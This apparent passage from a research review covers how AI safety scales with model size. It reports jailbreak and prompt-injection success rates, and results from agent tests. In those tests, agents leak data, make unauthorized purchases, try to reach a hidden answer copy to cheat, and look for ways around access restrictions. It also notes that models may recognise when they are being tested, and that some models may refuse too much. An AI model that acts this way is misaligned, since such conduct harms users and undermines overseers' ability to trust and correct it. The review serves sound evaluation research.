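| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 26.2% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
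| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 23.0% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 10.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 8.5% |

Even the cheapest GPT-6 model was much safer against jailbreaks than the best GPT-5.6 model, which was presumably larger but had older training. The gap is probably exaggerated, because OpenAI had its attacker models write the jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. Attacks aimed at GPT-6 from the start would give a fairer comparison.

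GPT-5.6 was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, but its ASR in that area barely changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company improved the filters for GPT-5.6 and then put more work into the model itself for Astra. Capability rose again with Astra, but resistance to these jailbreaks rose only at this step, after OpenAI had trained for it.

This resistance extended to at least one unfamiliar source of attacks. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data. OpenAI publishes only the combined rates, but even if all of Astra's failures had occurred in that half, the ASR there would be twice the overall rate, or about 5% for high-risk biology and 17% for cybersecurity. The unfamiliar attacker may still have used methods similar to those in training.

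Within GPT-6, the more capable tiers were safer on four of the five topics. On cybersecurity, Luna did better than Sol, though OpenAI warns that Luna's good results on another jailbreak test may partly reflect excessive refusals. The more capable GPT-5.6 tiers were not consistently safer on biology, or in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the versions added to ChatGPT in August. In that card, Sol was safer than Luna in four of the eight text categories and less safe in the other four.

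Larger models may have gained more from the new adversarial training, which would fit Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models are more sample-efficient. OpenAI may also have worked harder on Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

Training changes can also affect safety more than model tier does within a single generation. GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of unsafe answers on sexual content fell from 16.4% to 1.1% after its May update, then rose to 3.0% in June. Such updates usually keep the same base model, so a change in size is unlikely to explain these shifts.

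### Staying within limits during agent tasks

OpenAI also tests whether agents respect limits that nobody has restated for the task at hand. In simulated workplaces, outcomes such as leaked data and unauthorized purchases occurred in 19.7% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, 13.5% with Terra, 18.8% with Sol and 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Again, the generation mattered more than the tier. Instructions about when to ask the user for approval cut Sol's rate to 8.0% and Astra's to 3.0%.

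A more capable model can also be more likely to cheat. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard security puzzles and planted a second copy of the answer in the testing software, where the models were not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable model, tried to reach it in 59.6% of runs, and Luna tried in 19.7%. Sol succeeded in about 90% of the runs in which it tried and Luna in about half, so Luna may have tried less often partly because it was less able to reach the answer.

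None of the three GPT-6 models tried to cheat. OpenAI had penalized cheating on other tasks but had not built training tasks like this one, so the result is good evidence that the training carried over to a new situation, in the cheapest model as well as the strongest.

Safety behaviour transferred less completely to a test that OpenAI wrote after Astra had finished training. In each run, a warning or access restriction blocked the model. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly on its predecessor, while Luna improved a great deal.

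Some of this good behaviour could depend on the models recognizing that they are being tested. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 8.8% of runs, GPT-6 Sol's in 4.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.6%. GPT-6 Sol received 36% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 37% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks where any of the three models showed awareness. So the awareness that appears in written reasoning does not explain the improvement. But GPT-6 models control their written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and they could recognize a test without mentioning it.

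For instructions planted in web pages and files, the size of the improvement depends on who wrote the attacks. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red in its own test, where the attack success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On attacks collected by the security-testing company Gray Swan, it fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts succeeded, but this does not explain the smaller drop, because the rate per attempt would have fallen only about 3.5-fold if the attempts were independent. Astra's robustness seems to have carried over to outside attacks, though less fully than OpenAI's own test would suggest.

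### Government tests of safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading AI systems and measures how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one system as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly describes the time needed as rising from minutes to several hours over several generations. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

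These increases seem to follow investment more than capability. The effort needed for an attack rose only for certain models and certain kinds of request. If capability provided the protection, attacks of every kind should have become harder, because models tend to improve at many subjects together. Protection also varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable model that did badly in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, fits the same pattern.

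Progress has been uneven, for example in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. Yet the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and some kept working throughout long agent tasks. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expected to find more like them.

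Astra may be harder to jailbreak. Four private teams tested it with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI's own automated searches found new attacks that it then had to fix. Developers tend to invest most in protecting the models they consider most dangerous, as OpenAI did here. Capability and protection could therefore rise together from one generation to the next even if capability itself provides no protection.

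## Forecasting the safety of larger models

Developers have to plan the safety work for a new model before they can test it, so they need to estimate how often it will fail. The simplest guess is that it will behave like its predecessor. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* partly supports this guess. It found that refusal and compliance vary less within model families than between them, even across generations and sizes. But the guess can be badly wrong when training changes, as it would have been for GPT-6's resistance to jailbreaks.

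### Extending a line from small models

Another approach is to draw a line through the sizes already tested and continue it. Pal's results with jailbreak templates allow a check of this method, using the two smaller models in each family to forecast the largest. It makes sense to plot the log-odds of a harmful answer against the logarithm of parameter count, because a forecast made this way always stays between 0% and 100%. If the small models have $N_1$ and $N_2$ parameters and their attack success rates (ASRs) have log-odds $L_1$ and $L_2$, the forecast for a model with $N$ parameters is

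$$L = L_2 + (L_2 - L_1)\,\frac{\ln(N/N_2)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}.$$

For Qwen2.5, the rates of 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters and 51.2% at 7 billion have log-odds of 0.886 and 0.048. At 72 billion, the formula gives

$$L = 0.048 - 0.838 \times \frac{\ln(72/7)}{\ln(7/0.5)} = 0.048 - 0.838 \times 0.883 \approx -0.69,$$

which is an ASR of about 33%. For Llama, the rates are 65.6% at 1 billion and 53.8% at 3 billion, so at 70 billion

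$$L = 0.152 - 0.493 \times \frac{\ln(70/3)}{\ln(3/1)} = 0.152 - 0.493 \times 2.867 \approx -1.26,$$

or about 22%. The table compares these forecasts with the measured rates. The ranges allow only for the sampling error in 400 prompts per model. The last two rows repeat the exercise after subtracting every unclear reply from the ASR, as Pal did in a check for judge errors.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
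|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 33% | 22% |
| 95% range of the forecast | 25% to 43% | 10% to 43% |
| Measured | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Forecast, unclear replies subtracted | 38% | 25% |
| Measured, unclear replies subtracted | 11.2% | 15.3% |

The Llama forecast's apparent success is weak evidence because its range was wide enough to fit almost any plausible result. The small Llama models differ in size by a factor of three, and the forecast extends their trend to a model 23 times the size of the largest one. The Qwen forecast was too pessimistic by much more than sampling error can explain.

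Both forecasts were too high. Safety may improve faster at large sizes than a straight line predicts, but two points can't establish that, because a line passes exactly through any two points whether or not the true trend is straight. The largest models also differed from the small ones in how Pal ran them and, for Llama, in generation, so they could lie off the line even if size had no effect. A proper test would run at least five sizes from one generation in the same way and leave the largest out of the fit.

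### Forecasting the attacker too

Pal used the same templates for every model, but real attackers adapt their prompts. In *aiXamine* (2026), Gemini 3 scored 94.9 out of 100 for resisting a fixed set of jailbreaks and 20 against an adaptive attacker. Claude 4.5 scored 99.5 and 96 on the same two tests. A forecast based on the fixed set would have missed nearly all the difference between these two models.

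Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how an attack's success depends on the capabilities of the attacker and the target. They used language models as attackers, after removing their tendency to refuse, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. More capable attackers succeeded more often. For most targets, success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

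They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target $t$, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the median trend across targets was

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker scores 89.8%. For an attacker with that score, the formula gives an ASR of 64% against a target that scores 80%, 31% against one that also scores 89.8%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. But if the attacker improves as fast as the targets do, the ASR stays at 31% for every generation. The ASR of a model already in use can rise even if the model doesn't change, because stronger open models become available to attackers.

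The formula has had some predictive success. A curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for commercial reasoning models not used in the fitting. But capable targets also tend to be newer and to have had more safety training, so the curve does not show that capability itself protects them. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their exam scores, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median trend. The researchers suspect that these models refuse too much or had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

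The forecast for human attackers is even weaker, because no humans took part. When people attacked leading models in the two prompt-injection competitions, the models' capability was only weakly related to their robustness. Most of those attacks had a different aim, but the result is still a reason not to assume human attackers will soon become ineffective. The rates also count a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts worked, so they are not comparable with the single-request rates in Pal's study.

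### Average rates and particular failures

A developer might also want to know which prompts will break the next model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested to what extent prompts that break one model also break others of the same size. They did three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, which they call data recipes. They then safety-trained two copies of each resulting model on the same examples in different orders. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

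Chang and colleagues gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often each prompt got past the model's refusal. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for two copies of the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data. Which prompts get past a model's refusal therefore depends much more on the particular run than on the data.

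With a correlation of about 0.8, the models still have a lot in common, since some templates work well on all of them and some requests are easy for all of them to refuse. Specific failures carry over less well. A prompt that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so on 75% of copies from the same run, but on only 61% of models from another run on the same data. The most successful of 91 templates stayed first in 67% of comparisons within a run and 27% between runs.

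A larger model comes from a new pretraining run. So even if size made no difference, the prompts that break the current model would only partly predict which prompts break the next one. Developers who fix every known failure may still find that the next model fails on other prompts.

Average failure rates depended more on things a developer can plan. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training examples for 19%. But a single model's average failure rate was still a poor estimate of its recipe's average. The two typically differed by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them incorrectly 23.4% of the time.

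Most comparisons of model sizes use one model of each size, so differences of a few points could also come from chance in pretraining. The pretraining run had slightly less effect on which prompts worked at 1 billion parameters than at 150 or 300 million, but nobody has repeated the experiment at the sizes companies release, so it is unclear how large the effect is in commercial models. The judge also missed many refusals, and correcting for this lowers the average failure rate from 53% to 28%.

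### Why trends change direction

In 2022, a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks. In one, a model had to complete the sentence "A beagle is not a type of ___" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models guessed, while many larger ones chose "dog" because they had learned what a beagle is but did not account for the "not".

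McKenzie and colleagues call the easier question a distractor task. Small models can do neither task, so they score near chance. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, which makes them confidently wrong. A large enough model should be able to do the real task, and the trend would then reverse.

Google researchers tested a model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that performance recovered on six of the 11 tasks, improved steadily on one and kept falling on four. Adding a single solved example to the prompt stopped the steady fall on those four. The recovery was often incomplete, and on some tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues describe the distractor explanation as speculative.

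Improvement with scale can also reverse. One contest task asked models to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Models improved up to about $10^{21}$ operations of training compute, as they learned to do the task. With more compute they got worse, because they had also learned to follow the instructions inside the sentences.

Harmful requests in an unfamiliar language or format could produce either kind of turn. In the earlier hypothetical example, the ASR rose from 5% for the small model to 18% for the large one because the large model understood far more of the requests. Continuing the log-odds line for another step of the same length gives a forecast of 48%. But if the next model understands every request and refuses 97% of them, its ASR will be 3%. Forecasting comprehension and refusal separately would make this mistake less likely, because the forecast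 could account for how little room comprehension has left to grow.

Vulnerability sometimes peaks in the middle of a size range. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series had 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters, and smaller and larger models in each series did better. Developers can train each size differently, so differences in comprehension may not explain these peaks. A change in training between generations can also reverse a trend, as may have happened with sycophancy in the Gemini models.

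### Scores that track capability

Some safety scores are easy to forecast because they mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' rankings on that score with their rankings on safety tests. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge. A developer can confidently forecast that a more capable model will do better on these tests, but a better score is little evidence of whether the model will lie under pressure or act on what it knows about morality.

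Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer. The more capable models in their sample were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the sycophancy score. They also resisted jailbreaks slightly less well, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 for three sets of jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues mistakenly cite these jailbreak results as agreeing with their own finding that capable models are harder to attack. The two studies used different models and attacks, so both results could be right, but together they give little support for any general rule that links capability to jailbreak resistance.

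### Rare failures and untested languages

Even a finished model can fail in ways that testing misses, because a test may have a thousand requests while users send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate these failures from requests the model appears to handle safely. A request the model almost always refuses may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. They measure that probability for every test request and look at the highest values.

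Let $q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows a power law,

$$-\ln q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test requests. Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then $-\ln q$ falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third, for each tenfold increase in $n$. Continuing the pattern gives 4.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

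Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models, with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for judging whether a danger is remote but far too rough for comparing two similar models. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which understates the chance of any harmful answer.

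The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it forecasts what happens with more requests but gives no estimate for a new language, an attacker who adapts or a larger model. A developer could still apply it to each model size in a family and compare the tails as well as the averages.

Models with the same average attack success rate (ASR) can still differ greatly. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), four models all had an ASR of 0% on plain harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next token. The study also scored how much harmful behaviour there was among the other answers each model could have given. Mistral-7B scored 0.211, while the other three scored 0.004 or less. With 18 jailbreak templates, ASR reached 100% for three of the four models, including Qwen2.5 at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Since the two Qwen models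 had the same ASR in each test, neither test showed a trend that could be used to forecast the ASR of a larger one.

Forecasts for a new language have done better. Given one safe and one unsafe response, Zhang and colleagues' item response model assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe 94% of the time. When they left a whole language out of the fitting, the model still did so 87.5% of the time, while forecasts based on simple failure rates lost their predictive power.

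This probably works because models that refuse one kind of harm generally refuse others, so results in known languages give a good estimate of a model's general robustness. But the test measures only how well a forecast ranks the responses, and a forecast could rank them well and still get the failure rate in the new language badly wrong. The method also needs results from the model itself in other languages, so it cannot forecast the safety of a model that does not exist yet.

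Once a model exists, its developer can have it answer a sample of real user messages before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was a more accurate forecast than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. Where rates changed less, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. Assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the old one is hard to improve on unless the rate changes substantially, which is when developers most need a better forecast.

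### What a usable forecast must specify

"The larger model will be safer" is too vague to test. A testable forecast might be: "There is an 80% probability that a 400-billion-parameter model, trained on the same English-only safety data as our 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, will answer between 5% and 20% of these 500 Zulu requests harmfully." The forecast would also have to specify who or what judges the answers, the sampling settings and the number of attempts at each request.

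A forecast has to specify the kind of input shift, because a model can improve with size on reworded requests but get worse on templates, as happened in Wang, Qin and colleagues' refusal training. It also has to specify which languages and formats the safety data cover. In the RefusEU experiment, the choice of training languages affected which of the two models was safer, so no one could have predicted the safer model from size alone.

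A forecast about attacks needs to describe the attacker's ability, budget and access to the model, and to give a date. Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained ground when both sides doubled their compute, so a forecast in which only the defence improves will be too optimistic.

Forecasters also need to specify whether they are predicting the ASR on shifted inputs or the log-odds shift. Either way, they should include comprehension and over-refusal, so that a model cannot meet the target by misunderstanding Zulu or refusing every request in it.

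The hardest part of forecasting is estimating the uncertainty. Sampling error is easy to calculate, but the forecast range also has to allow for judge errors, differences between pretraining runs and the possibility that the trend changes at larger scales. Developers can find out how wide the range should be by using their smaller existing models to forecast results for their larger ones, then counting how often the actual results fall within the range. They should also record the forecast for the next model before testing it, so that they cannot adjust the method to fit the result.
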